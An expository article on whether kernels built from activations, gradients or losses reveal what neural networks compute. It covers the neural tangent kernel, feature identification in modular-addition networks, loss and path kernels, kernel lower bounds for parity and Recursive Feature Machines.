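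*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert into February. It does not use the circle, which would mean rotating August by half a turn. The researchers copied part of the activation at layer 18 from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to output the sum, such as 14, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 had different effects, although both correspond to September.

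The circle was present at the word "August" throughout, but at the position where the model forms its answer, it appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The calculation also needs a starting point, which a symmetric circle lacks, because August counts as 8 only if January counts as 1. These results come from addition questions in one model, and the circle may well serve other purposes. Still, they show that a representation's geometry can clearly match the calendar without being what the model uses to calculate.

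The second condition, that success depends on the match, is harder to test because it requires a standard of success. Iwan Williams looks for that standard in how a model is trained. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, while later training on human ratings can reward it for being right. If Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków, "Warsaw" would still be a good prediction of what people write, but it would be the wrong answer.

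The closest test found is a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues shifted two models' activations for city names along directions that encoded latitude and longitude. Shifts away from the true position made the models clearly worse at naming the city's country, and shifts towards it helped slightly. But both models had learned only to predict text, and the experiment scored their answers against geography. It also did not test whether the models instead rely on which place names occur together.

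A decisive test would need cases in which co-occurrence in text differs from relations in the world. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra". Researchers could then push a layer's geometry towards the country-capital relation in one run and towards co-occurrence in another, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

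## Can a kernel built from gradients show what a network computes?

A layer's kernel depends only on that layer's activations, so it can't show which activations the later layers use. A gradient kernel compares two inputs by how the network's output on each would respond to changes in the weights, and this response depends on the later layers too. In small networks whose solutions researchers already know, the gradient kernel's leading eigenvectors closely match the features of those solutions. However, some matches come from the way the inputs are encoded, and others could be found from the activations alone. No general theory predicts when such matches will occur in other networks.

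### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objects to methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation. It argues that these methods tend to find features of the activations, which describe the layer's statistics, instead of features of the model, which the network uses in its computation. The essay mainly discusses sparse autoencoders, but the objection applies equally to a layer kernel and its principal components.

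In one of its examples, the inputs are pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. The activations still trace out the curve, although nothing in the network depends on it. In another example, a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder will learn four features, one for each combination, because one active feature per object is sparser than two. The activations alone do not show whether later layers use the four combinations or use colour and shape separately.

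A third example has ten ReLUs that together approximate x². Only the direction given by the output weights affects the output. The other nine directions in the ten-dimensional space are by-products. If a layer computes thousands of such functions at once, the by-products may even look meaningful, because each varies on inputs relevant to some subtask.

A description of a layer can be useful even if it differs from the one the network uses. Someone monitoring a model for red squares may not care whether later layers treat them as one feature or two. But a claim about what the network computes needs evidence from outside the layer. The essay suggests using weights, gradients or several layers at once, but says that probably no existing method handles all of its examples.

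### What the gradients add

Let f(x) be one output of the network and ∇f(x) its gradient with respect to all the weights. The gradient kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

It is a sum of contributions from the individual weight matrices. Suppose a matrix W turns activations h into the next layer's inputs z = Wh, and let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to z. By the chain rule, the contribution of W is

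[h(x)·h(x′)] × [g(x)·g(x′)].

The first factor is the layer kernel. The second compares how the output depends on z for the two inputs, so it reflects all the computation after W. Two inputs with similar activations can therefore have a low kernel value if later layers process them differently.

This answers the objection only in part. For the output weights, g is constant, so their contribution is the kernel of the last hidden layer. If the output is 1·u + 0·v, its gradient with respect to the two weights is (u, v), and the kernel gives the unused v as much weight as u. The kernel therefore reflects both what the output uses now and what it would use after a small change to the weights. In the example with x², all nine by-products remain in this contribution. The contribution from the incoming weights is more selective, because the gradient with respect to a unit's incoming weights is zero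 if the unit has no effect on the output.

### When the neural tangent kernel predicts the trained network

Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018 to describe training. If the weights move only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the network is close to a linear function of the change:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀).

This approximation is a linear model whose fixed features are the gradients. As Bietti and Mairal (2019) explain in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, it becomes exact as the width goes to infinity, if the initial weights are scaled suitably. In that limit the kernel no longer depends on the particular random weights and stays constant throughout training. Researchers call this regime "lazy training" because the weights barely move.

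With squared error, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies the vector of errors on the training inputs by I − ηK. This multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the network learns functions with large eigenvalues first. If the network's output starts at zero, training ends at the solution of kernel regression with no ridge penalty, so the theory of learning curves for fixed kernels applies.

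For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and inputs of length 1, Bietti and Mairal give the kernel as

[2ρ(π − arccos ρ) + √(1 − ρ²)]/π,

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. For the four corners of the square, scaled to length 1, the kernel is 2 for a corner with itself, 1/π for neighbouring corners and 0 for opposite ones. The first coordinate has eigenvalue 2 and exclusive-or has 2 − 2/π, or about 1.36. After ten steps with η = 0.1, the remaining error is 11% for the first coordinate and 23% for exclusive-or.

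When training changes only the readout of the same wide layer, the eigenvalue of exclusive-or is 36% of the first coordinate's. Training all the weights raises this to 68%, which makes exclusive-or relatively easier to learn. Bietti and Mairal prove more generally that the NTK's function space approximates functions better than the space for the last layer alone. However, the NTK's functions are less smooth. The distance between two inputs' features can be proportional to the square root of the distance between the inputs, so even a function with a small norm can change quickly over short distances.

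Real networks usually leave the lazy regime. In *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks*, Shilton, Rana and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings of a gap between the NTK's predictions and how networks perform. They derive an exact kernel for bounded changes in the weights, in networks of any width, and prove that the NTK is its first-order approximation. Their exact account of a training step contains terms that the NTK omits, including interactions between features and between training inputs.

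### The kernel after training

The empirical NTK uses the same formula with the weights of an actual network, usually after training. It reliably predicts how a small enough change in the weights will alter the outputs. If the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, the kernel's RKHS also contains the network's own function, because the gradient with respect to the output weights includes those activations.

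Experiments are needed to tell whether regression with this kernel would recover the network's function from the training labels. In 2020, Stanislav Fort and colleagues found that the kernels of image networks changed rapidly in the first few passes through the data and more steadily afterwards. Regression with the kernel from partway through training could match the accuracy of the full network. Training had already adapted that kernel to the task, so such a match does not mean that the network was lazy.

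The kernel's leading eigenvectors also need not show what the network computes. For example, the network of four ReLUs that computes exclusive-or has an empirical NTK equal to 4.5 times the identity. Its output weights contribute the layer kernel, which is 4 times the identity. Each corner activates only one unit, and the incoming weights of these units contribute another 0.5 times the identity, with the ReLU's slope at zero taken to be 0. Every labelling of the corners therefore has the same eigenvalue, so the spectrum does not distinguish exclusive-or from any other labelling.

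Like a layer kernel, a gradient kernel can differ greatly between two networks that compute the same function. If we multiply one unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network still computes exclusive-or. But the kernel entry for that unit's corner rises from 4.5 to about 400, and the leading eigenvector is now concentrated on a single corner.

### Fifty features in a smaller layer

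Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, conjectures that the leading eigenvectors of the empirical NTK track the features that trained networks learn. An eigenvector ψ assigns a number to every input in a dataset, as a feature does, and the sum Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ)K(xᵢ, x) extends it to new inputs. The networks in the experiments were not trained in the lazy regime, so NTK theory motivates the conjecture but does not directly support it.

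The first test used toy models of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Such a model receives a list of features, most of them zero, compresses it into a smaller number of hidden units and reconstructs it as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The training loss weights some features more heavily than others. With 50 features, the eigenvalues of the empirical NTK dropped sharply after the 50th, and the leading eigenvectors matched the individual features.

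The hidden layer's kernel could not have shown this, because its rank is at most the number of hidden units. The gradient kernel can have a higher rank, since W has 50 weights for every hidden unit. The output ReLUs also help to separate features that overlap in the hidden layer. When an output's ReLU is off, the gradient of that output is zero, so its kernel compares only the inputs that turn the ReLU on.

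The match depended on rescaling the kernel by a power of the features' importances, which changes the order and spacing of the eigenvalues. If two features have the same eigenvalue, say 3, any two perpendicular mixtures of their eigenvectors are also eigenvectors, and a standard algorithm may return the mixtures. Multiplying the second feature's output by 0.9 lowers its eigenvalue to 2.43 (3 × 0.9²), and the mixtures are no longer eigenvectors. The experimenter chose the importances in the toy model, but they are unknown for a language model.

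### Addition modulo 29

The second test used a network whose solution researchers understand in detail. The task is to add two numbers a and b and keep the remainder after division by 29, so 20 and 15 give 6. There are 841 pairs, and Lin trained the network on 70% of them. It has 512 hidden units, which square their inputs, and one output for each possible answer. Some time after the network fitted the training pairs perfectly, its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped from 0% to 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

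Andrey Gromov described the solution in 2023. It uses waves with the frequencies θₖ = 2πk/29, for k from 1 to 14. Before squaring, a hidden unit receives approximately

cos(θₖa + α) + cos(θₖb + β),

where the phases α and β differ from unit to unit. Squaring this sum produces the cross term

2cos(θₖa + α)cos(θₖb + β) = cos(θₖ(a + b) + α + β) + cos(θₖ(a − b) + α − β).

The unit's weight to the output for answer q is roughly cos(θₖq + α + β). Added up over many units with random phases, all the other terms cancel, and what remains is proportional to

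Σₖ cos(θₖ(a + b − q)).

For the correct answer, every cosine is 1 and the sum is 14. For each of the other 28 answers, the sum is −½.

Each of the 14 frequencies has a sine and a cosine, so there are 28 waves in each of a, b, a + b and a − b. The spectrum of the empirical NTK, averaged over the outputs, had two blocks of 56 eigenvalues with a sharp drop after each. Lin scored the overlap between a block and a set of waves by summing the squared inner products between their basis vectors. The score is 28 if the block contains the whole set. The first block contained the waves in a and b, with a score of 27.54 for a. The second contained those in a + b and a − b, with a score of 26.53 for a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

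The first block existed before training. The part of the kernel that comes from the first layer's weights contains the factor x·x′, where x encodes each number by a single 1 among 29 entries. This factor is zero unless two input pairs (a, b) share a number in the same position. With random weights, the kernel is nearly unchanged if every a or every b shifts by the same amount, so its eigenvectors are waves, like those of the co-occurrence table for the months. These waves come from the encoding of the inputs and the symmetry of the task, although the trained network does use them.

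The second block is better evidence of learning because its overlap with the waves in a + b was small at first and rose throughout grokking. It rose fastest when accuracy on the unseen pairs began to improve.

### What the rotation adds

The match does not by itself show that the network uses waves. The 28 waves in a + b span every mean-zero function of the sum modulo 29, so a network with a separate detector for each possible sum could have the same 28-dimensional space. The second block shows that the kernel distinguishes pairs by their sum and difference, but the evidence that the network does this with waves comes from its weights.

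Single eigenvectors do not settle the question, because eigenvalues within a block are close together and the eigenvectors can be mixtures of many frequencies. In the October 2025 version of the paper, Lin rotated them using a Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much a function changes between neighbouring values. For a function s of the numbers on a 29-step cycle, it computes

2s(j) − s(j + 1) − s(j − 1).

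A wave of frequency k is an eigenvector of the Laplacian, with eigenvalue 2 − 2cos θₖ. Each frequency has a different eigenvalue, so the Laplacian separates the frequencies, but the sine and cosine of each one share an eigenvalue. The Laplacian would extract the same waves from any block that contained all functions of the sum, so the rotation makes the features easier to read but isn't by itself evidence that the network computes with them.

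### A transformer with two frequencies

A later experiment with a one-layer transformer avoids part of this problem. The transformer also learned addition modulo 29, but it used only a few frequencies, which varied with the random seed and were k = 1 and k = 12 in the main run. A match with the four waves at these frequencies is informative because these waves span only a small part of the space of functions of the sum.

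The top five eigenvectors for the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores, had an overlap of 3.97 out of 4 with the waves in a + b at the two frequencies. The top five for the weights leading into the feedforward layer had an overlap of 3.89 with combined waves in the separate inputs a and b. Random vectors scored about 0.1. Four more seeds gave the same general pattern, though it was weaker in the runs that had not fully generalised.

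Some of these results could have been obtained without gradients. Lin shows that, for a single output, the unembedding matrix contributes the kernel of the activations just before it to the gradient kernel, and the weights leading out of the feedforward layer contribute the kernel of that layer's hidden activations times a constant. In both cases, uncentred kernel PCA of the activations would give the same eigenvectors. Only the results for the attention weights and the weights leading into the feedforward layer can show whether the sensitivity factor adds anything.

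### A small language model, and the cost

The same paper now includes a test on Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model from Google with 18 blocks. Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and labelled the next word by grammatical type, such as noun or past-tense verb. At each block, the method found 25 eigenvectors for one matrix of feedforward weights, and PCA of the block's activations gave another 25 directions for comparison. For each label, Lin used half of the passages to choose the best direction of each kind and the other half to test it.

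The table shows AUROC scores for some of the labels. AUROC is the probability that a random passage with the label scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Grammar of the next word | Empirical NTK | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

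The gradient kernel did better than PCA on 13 of 14 labels, by about 0.03 on average over all 14. Across this and three further samples of passages, it did better in 49 of 55 comparisons. The advantage is consistent, but its cause is unclear. The gradient kernel uses the feedforward layer's hidden activations, while the PCA used the residual stream, to which that layer adds its output. PCA of the hidden activations might have closed some of the gap. The labels also describe the next word, which the model predicts, and this favours a method that uses gradients of the output over one that describes everything in the activations.

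Lin describes the evidence as correlational, since no experiment changed an eigenvector's feature and observed the effect on the model. The model is also tiny by current standards. Calculating the kernel directly is already impractical at this scale because it requires the gradient of every output on every input. For 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million weights, these gradients contain 10¹³ numbers, or 40 terabytes.

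The Lanczos algorithm finds the leading eigenvectors of the kernel JJᵀ without storing J, the table of gradients. To multiply the kernel by a vector v, the algorithm computes Jᵀv and then J(Jᵀv), each by automatic differentiation on small batches of inputs. Lin used 2k such products to approximate k eigenvectors, or 900 products for 25 eigenvectors at each of 18 blocks. Using gradients of the 640 units in the final hidden layer, instead of the 262,144 token scores that are linear functions of them, also saves a great deal of memory, but each product still requires a pass through the whole dataset.

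### Correlating losses under small weight changes

A gradient describes the network at one setting of its weights, although many other settings compute the same function. To reduce this dependence, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, sample many settings near the trained weights w* and measure which inputs' losses rise and fall together. If ℓ(x; w) is the loss on input x with weights w, their kernel is

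K(x, x′) = Cov[ℓ(x; w), ℓ(x′; w)],

where the probability of sampling w is proportional to

exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2).

L is the training loss. The first factor favours weights with low loss, and the second keeps w close to w*. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation.

For small changes near a minimum of L, the kernel is approximately

∇ℓ(x)ᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹∇ℓ(x′),

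where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. With a large γ, this is close to an ordinary inner product of loss gradients. With a smaller γ, weight directions in which the training loss rises steeply count for less. The loss kernel can thus emphasise quite different directions from the leading eigenvectors of the empirical NTK, which often correspond to the steep ones.

Adam and colleagues first tested the method on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. If two tasks depend on separate weights, the sampling distribution splits into two independent parts, so the covariance between their losses must be zero. On 10,000 inputs, covariances between addition and division were close to zero, while those within each task were often much larger. A two-dimensional map of the correlations had one cluster for each operation and a small third cluster for problems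 that divide zero by another number, where the answer is always zero.

This agrees with the prediction but does not show that the two tasks use separate weights. Covariances can be small for other reasons, and the tasks had separate vocabularies, which made them easy to tell apart from the input alone.

Adam and colleagues then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier from 2014, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Images with correlated losses often had related labels in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For example, dogs lay near other mammals and far from vehicles. In a separate experiment, they gave 1,000 training images wrong labels. The average variance of the loss was 2.14 for these images and 1.11 for the rest. This difference would help to detect examples that a network has memorised.

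Such maps do not necessarily show what a network has learned. Ten sampling steps were enough to recover the images' labels perfectly from an untrained network, because images with the same label share output weights and their losses therefore move together. Adam and colleagues removed links between images with the same label before drawing their maps for this reason. The maps also depend on γ. Neighbouring images tended to share colours when γ was low and categories when it was high. Computing the kernel for the ImageNet photographs took three hours on four A100 processors.

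### Exact kernels for the whole of training

Some results do hold exactly for networks outside the lazy regime, but only by letting the kernel change during training. With very small steps, the output on x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ),

where Kₜ is the empirical NTK at time t and ℓᵢ′ is the derivative of the loss on training input xᵢ with respect to the output. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, adds up these changes to write the trained network as

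f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ), with K_path(x, x′) = ∫ Kₜ(x, x′) dt.

Here f₀ is the untrained network. The formula resembles the representer theorem, and Domingos concludes that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples. He also questions the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations.

The coefficient aᵢ is an average of −ℓᵢ′ over training, weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ), so it depends on the new input x. Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine do not. If the coefficients can vary with x without restriction, we learn very little about a network from writing it in this form, because any function f can be written this way with a single training input x₁ by setting a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁), as long as K(x, x₁) is never zero.

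In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) remove both the dependence on x and the assumption of very small steps. For each training step, they average the new input's gradient along the straight line between the weights before and after the step. They keep the training inputs' gradients at their values from the start of the step, because those values determined its direction. In general, this gives a sum of kernel machines, one for each step.

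For classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, the sum reduces to a single kernel machine. If the outputs are log probabilities, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's output is always −1, so the coefficients are constant. The untrained network must also give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting the final layer's initial weights to zero. In their experiments, the kernel reproduced the predictions of small image networks to within rounding error.

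Even an exact formula of this kind explains less than it seems to, because it follows from adding up the changes during training and would also hold for a network that had learned nothing useful. The kernel also already contains what the network learned. In the network that adds modulo 29, the block of eigenvectors for a + b grew during training, so its path kernel includes the result of learning to add. This also weakens the doubt about learned representations, because the gradients in the kernel depend on the activations, which training changes.

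For the same reason, the learning curves of fixed kernels do not apply to a path kernel. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a related kernel, built from gradients of the loss, to bound the error on new data. The kernel's path depends on the training algorithm, training set and training time, so the kernel can be computed only after the network has been trained.

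Path kernels are more useful for tracing a prediction back to training examples, because each example has its own term in the sum. But the exact method requires the weights at every training step and the gradients for all the training inputs at each step. For a model with 100 million weights, storing the weights alone for 1,000 steps would take 400 gigabytes.

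## Why do fixed kernels fail on parity when trained networks succeed?

The parity of a string of bits depends on whether an even or an odd number of them are −1. A kernel chosen in advance needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the string to learn every parity function, whereas gradient descent can provably train a network to compute some of them. The main obstacle is that the kernel is fixed. A kernel machine that adapts its kernel to the labels can learn modular addition, and the kernel of a trained layer may represent parity perfectly. But the best-known way to adapt a kernel does not help with the parity of all the bits.

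### Parity functions are orthogonal

Write an input x as d bits, each +1 or −1, and let S be a subset of the positions. The parity function of S is the product of the bits in it:

χ_S(x) = Πᵢ∈S xᵢ.

Exclusive-or is the parity of both bits when d = 2. There are 2ᵈ parity functions on d bits, one for each subset of the bits, including the empty subset, whose parity is always 1.

When we multiply two parity functions, every bit that occurs in both drops out because its square is 1. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ is x₁x₃. If all inputs are equally likely, any product with at least one bit left averages zero, because flipping that bit changes the sign. The average of χ_S(x)χ_T(x) is therefore 1 if S and T are the same subset and 0 otherwise. Different parity functions are thus orthogonal, so a predictor that always outputs x₁x₂x₃ agrees with x₁x₂x₄ on only half of the inputs.

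### The dimension bound

In *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, Daniel Hsu (2025) shows that orthogonality alone limits every fixed kernel. By the representer theorem, a kernel method trained on n inputs predicts with Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x). The labels affect only the coefficients αᵢ, so the prediction lies in the same space W, which has at most n dimensions, whatever the target.

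Now take N orthogonal targets φ₁, …, φ_N, each with a mean square of 1. The closest function to φⱼ in W is its projection Pφⱼ, and the remaining mean squared error is 1 − ‖Pφⱼ‖². Lengths here are root mean squares over the inputs, not RKHS norms. If u₁, …, u_m are perpendicular functions of length 1 that span W, then

Σⱼ ‖Pφⱼ‖² = Σₖ Σⱼ ⟨uₖ, φⱼ⟩² ≤ m ≤ n.

The first inequality holds because the sum over j is the squared length of the part of uₖ that lies along the targets, which cannot exceed 1. The average error ε over the N targets is therefore at least 1 − n/N, so

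n ≥ (1 − ε)N.

For 20 bits there are 1,048,576 parity functions. A fixed kernel needs at least about 944,000 examples, or 90% of all possible inputs, to reach an average error of 0.1. If the target is always a parity of three bits, there are only 1,140 candidates and the minimum falls to 1,026 examples.

Twenty inputs are enough to identify any of the million functions. If input i has −1 in position i and +1 everywhere else, its label is −1 exactly when position i belongs to S. A kernel method given these 20 examples still has an average error of at least 0.99998, whereas always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The same bound holds for any 20 inputs chosen independently of the target. Hsu points out that other efficient algorithms can learn parities from chosen inputs even when some labels are wrong, so kernel methods cannot exploit the choice of inputs the way those algorithms do.

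### What the bound leaves open

Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) show in *Approximate is Good Enough* that such bounds cover every method that trades training error against the RKHS norm, as well as kernels with random features, such as the NTK of a randomly initialised network. Randomness does not help with parities under squared error, although for some other families of functions a random feature map needs exponentially fewer features than an exact one.

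Penalising the sum of the absolute weights, instead of their squares, avoids the bound. With one feature for each parity function, an algorithm using this penalty can identify the right one from few examples. But it must search a million features explicitly, because the kernel trick no longer applies.

The bound also applies to squared error, not classification error. A predictor that outputs 0.01·χ_S(x) has the right sign on every input, so it classifies perfectly, yet its mean squared error is 0.98. Kamath and colleagues wrote in 2020 that proving an equally strong bound for classification error by the same technique would resolve a long-standing question in circuit complexity.

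Finally, the bound is an average over targets, so it gives no useful limit for a single target. The kernel χ_S(x)χ_S(x′) learns χ_S from one example. The parity of all d bits is a single function, so N = 1 and the bound requires only one example.

### Rotation-invariant kernels and the longest parity

Simon and colleagues fill this last gap for rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. The Gaussian kernel, the polynomial kernels and the NTK of a fully connected network are all of this kind. On strings of ±1, such a kernel depends only on the number of positions where the strings differ. It is therefore a function of the products x₁x₁′, …, x_dx_d′, and we can write that function as a weighted sum of parities. Since the parity of the products is χ_S(x)χ_S(x′),

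k(x, x′) = Σ_S η_S χ_S(x)χ_S(x′).

This is the form in Mercer's theorem, so the parity functions are the kernel's eigenfunctions. Permuting the input positions does not change the kernel, so the eigenvalue η_S depends only on the size of S.

For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, each extra bit in a parity function multiplies its eigenvalue by tanh(1/σ²). With σ = 2 the factor is 0.245, so the parity of 21 bits has an eigenvalue about 6 × 10⁻¹³ times that of a single bit. A narrower kernel brings the factor closer to 1, but then all two million parity functions on 21 bits share a fixed total learnability almost equally.

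*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* proved that, for fully connected networks, the eigenvalues never increase as the size of S goes through 1, 3, 5 and so on. If d is odd, the parity of all the bits therefore has the smallest eigenvalue of the 2ᵈ⁻¹ parities of odd size. According to the approximate formula for learnability, it also has the smallest learnability L. Since learnabilities sum to at most n, L is at most n/2ᵈ⁻¹. The error is at least (1 − L)², which gives

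n ≥ 2ᵈ⁻¹(1 − √ε).

A fixed kernel needs about 717,000 examples, or a third of all possible inputs, to learn parity on 21 bits with an error of 0.1. The result also applies to very wide fully connected networks in the lazy regime, so such a network must leave that regime to learn a long parity from few examples.

### A network that provably learns some parities

Daniely and Malach (2020) prove in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* that, for a particular input distribution, gradient descent can succeed where fixed features fail. The label is the parity of k of the d bits, where k is odd and at least 3. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits are random.

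The first theorem covers any fixed map to F features with values between −1 and 1, followed by a linear readout whose weights have length at most B. It measures the hinge loss, max(1 − yŷ, 0), where y is the label and ŷ the prediction. If k ≤ d/16, then for some choice of the relevant bits the loss is at least

½ − √F·B/(2ᵏ√2).

The loss can fall far below ½ only if the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially with k. The limit is ½ rather than 1 because half of the inputs are easy. In that half, the relevant bits are all equal and, because k is odd, their average equals the label. On the other half, which is uniform, the average is uncorrelated with the label, so using it as the prediction gives an overall loss of exactly ½.

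The second theorem says that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer can make the loss as small as we like. The easy half of the inputs makes this possible. With uniform inputs alone, no single bit correlates with the label, so the first gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter. With the mixture, each relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label and every other bit has none. After one step, some hidden units have nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and almost no weight on the others. These units are ReLUs of the sum s of the relevant bits, and parity depends only on s. For k = 3,

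χ_S(x) = −1 + ReLU(s + 3) − 2·ReLU(s + 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 1),

which gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 for s = −3, −1, 1 and 3.

After the first step, training only has to find the readout weights. In the proof, the first layer stays close to where that step left it, so the later steps resemble learning with a fixed kernel. Adapting the features once is enough for the exponential advantage.

The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but its bound on the loss becomes small only if the number of hidden units grows faster than k¹⁶ and d grows faster than k³⁴. It also does not show how networks perform without the easy half. Hsu notes that no efficient algorithm is known to learn all parities from uniformly random inputs with some wrong labels, and that researchers conjecture none exists.

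### Parity in a trained layer's kernel

A trained layer can represent parity despite these limits. If the layer's only unit outputs χ_S(x), the layer kernel is χ_S(x)χ_S(x′). Its Gram matrix has rank one, and parity has norm 1 in its RKHS because the readout weight is 1. Regression with this kernel learns χ_S from one example, but only because the examples that trained the network have already determined the kernel. The conservation law still holds, since every function orthogonal to χ_S has zero learnability.

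Parity is a useful test of whether a layer has learned something, because a general-purpose kernel on the raw bits has a tiny eigenvalue for a parity over many bits. If a layer's kernel has a large eigenvalue for the same parity, the input encoding is unlikely to explain it.

A layer's kernel depends only on the layer's outputs, not on how the network computed them. For four bits, one network might compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ and then multiply them. Another might add up the bits and apply a zigzag function to the sum, and a third might store the answers to all 16 inputs. If the last layer of each network has a single unit that outputs the parity, all three have the same last-layer kernel. Their earlier kernels can differ because the intermediate results differ, for instance in whether x₁x₂ has a large eigenvalue.

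### Modular arithmetic without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested whether a kernel machine can learn a discrete task if its kernel adapts to the labels. They used the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which alternates between fitting a kernel regression and reweighting the input directions by how steeply the fit changes along them. The tasks were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Each input joins the one-hot encodings of two numbers a and b, giving 122 coordinates, and the regression has one output for each possible answer. They used a Gaussian kernel and the quadratic kernel (xᵀMx′)², where M is the matrix that the RFM learns.

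M starts as the identity, so both kernels initially depend only on how many numbers two pairs share in the same position. The pair (20, 15) is similar to other pairs that begin with 20 or end with 15, none of which sum to 35. It is no more similar to (1, 34), which also sums to 35, than to an unrelated pair. Relabelling the numbers would leave both kernels unchanged, so neither favours addition.

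Every fit was exact, so the training error was zero from the first iteration. For about eight iterations, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero and the test error hardly changed, even when measured only on the correct answer's output. Accuracy then rose quickly to 100%, which shows that grokking can occur without a network or gradient descent.

Meanwhile M changed gradually. It consists of four 61 × 61 blocks, two of which link the first number to the second. For addition and subtraction, these two blocks became circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place. Their deviation from this pattern fell almost steadily over the first ten iterations, while the test error barely changed. For multiplication and division, the circulant pattern appears only after the nonzero numbers are put in the order of the powers of 2 modulo 61, which turns multiplication into addition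 of exponents. Without this reordering, only the block structure is visible.

Mallinar and colleagues found similar features in networks with one hidden layer of squaring units, trained on half of the pairs. The matrix W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ is the first layer's weights, also had circulant blocks, and its correlation with the square root of the network's own average gradient outer product (AGOP) was between 0.924 and 0.955.

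### Why circulant features help with addition

For addition, suppose that the entry of M linking first number i to second number j depends only on i − j, and call it c(i − j). If the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) share no number in the same position, then

xᵀMx′ = c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b) + a constant.

When the two pairs have the same sum, a − b′ equals a′ − b, so the two terms are equal. For (20, 15) and (1, 34), both terms are c(−14). For (20, 15) and (1, 40), which have different sums, the terms are c(−20) and c(−14). If the values of c are random with variance v, squaring the expression makes pairs with the same sum more similar by 2v on average, and regression can use this difference on pairs outside the training set.

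This argument requires only that the values of c differ from one another. Mallinar and colleagues confirmed this by filling the blocks with random circulant values. An ordinary Gaussian kernel machine using these features, without iterations, did better than the RFM that had to learn its own. Networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs also benefited, reaching 100% accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs but not within 3,000 epochs on the original ones.

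The RFM's values of c have to come from the training data. According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), Tomàs Bernal and colleagues found that RFMs generalise on such tasks only when something breaks the symmetry of the data. A short calculation suggests why. A predictor that adds exactly can compute its output for answer q by multiplying coordinate i of the first number by coordinate j of the second and summing the products over all i and j with i + j = q. In this predictor's AGOP, c(i − j) is the share of training pairs whose difference a − b equals i − j. These shares vary by chance in a random subset of the pairs, but if all pairs are present, the shares are equal, v is zero and the advantage disappears.

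Mallinar and colleagues also prove that kernel regression implements the Fourier solution that networks find, provided it is trained on all pairs and given a suitable block-circulant matrix for each answer. Because the theorem assumes these matrices and leaves no pairs to predict, it does not prove that RFMs learn the Fourier algorithm, although *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* describes it as such a proof. The evidence that RFMs learn such features from only some of the pairs comes from experiments, in which they needed about a quarter of the pairs for arithmetic modulo 97.

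### Wrong labels

RFMs can match networks on clean data, but Pasternak's master's thesis, *K-Inverse-RFM* (2025), found a large gap when some training labels were wrong. The training data were half of the pairs modulo 61. As the share of wrong labels rose to 32%, the networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while the RFMs' fell sharply and ended 68 percentage points lower.

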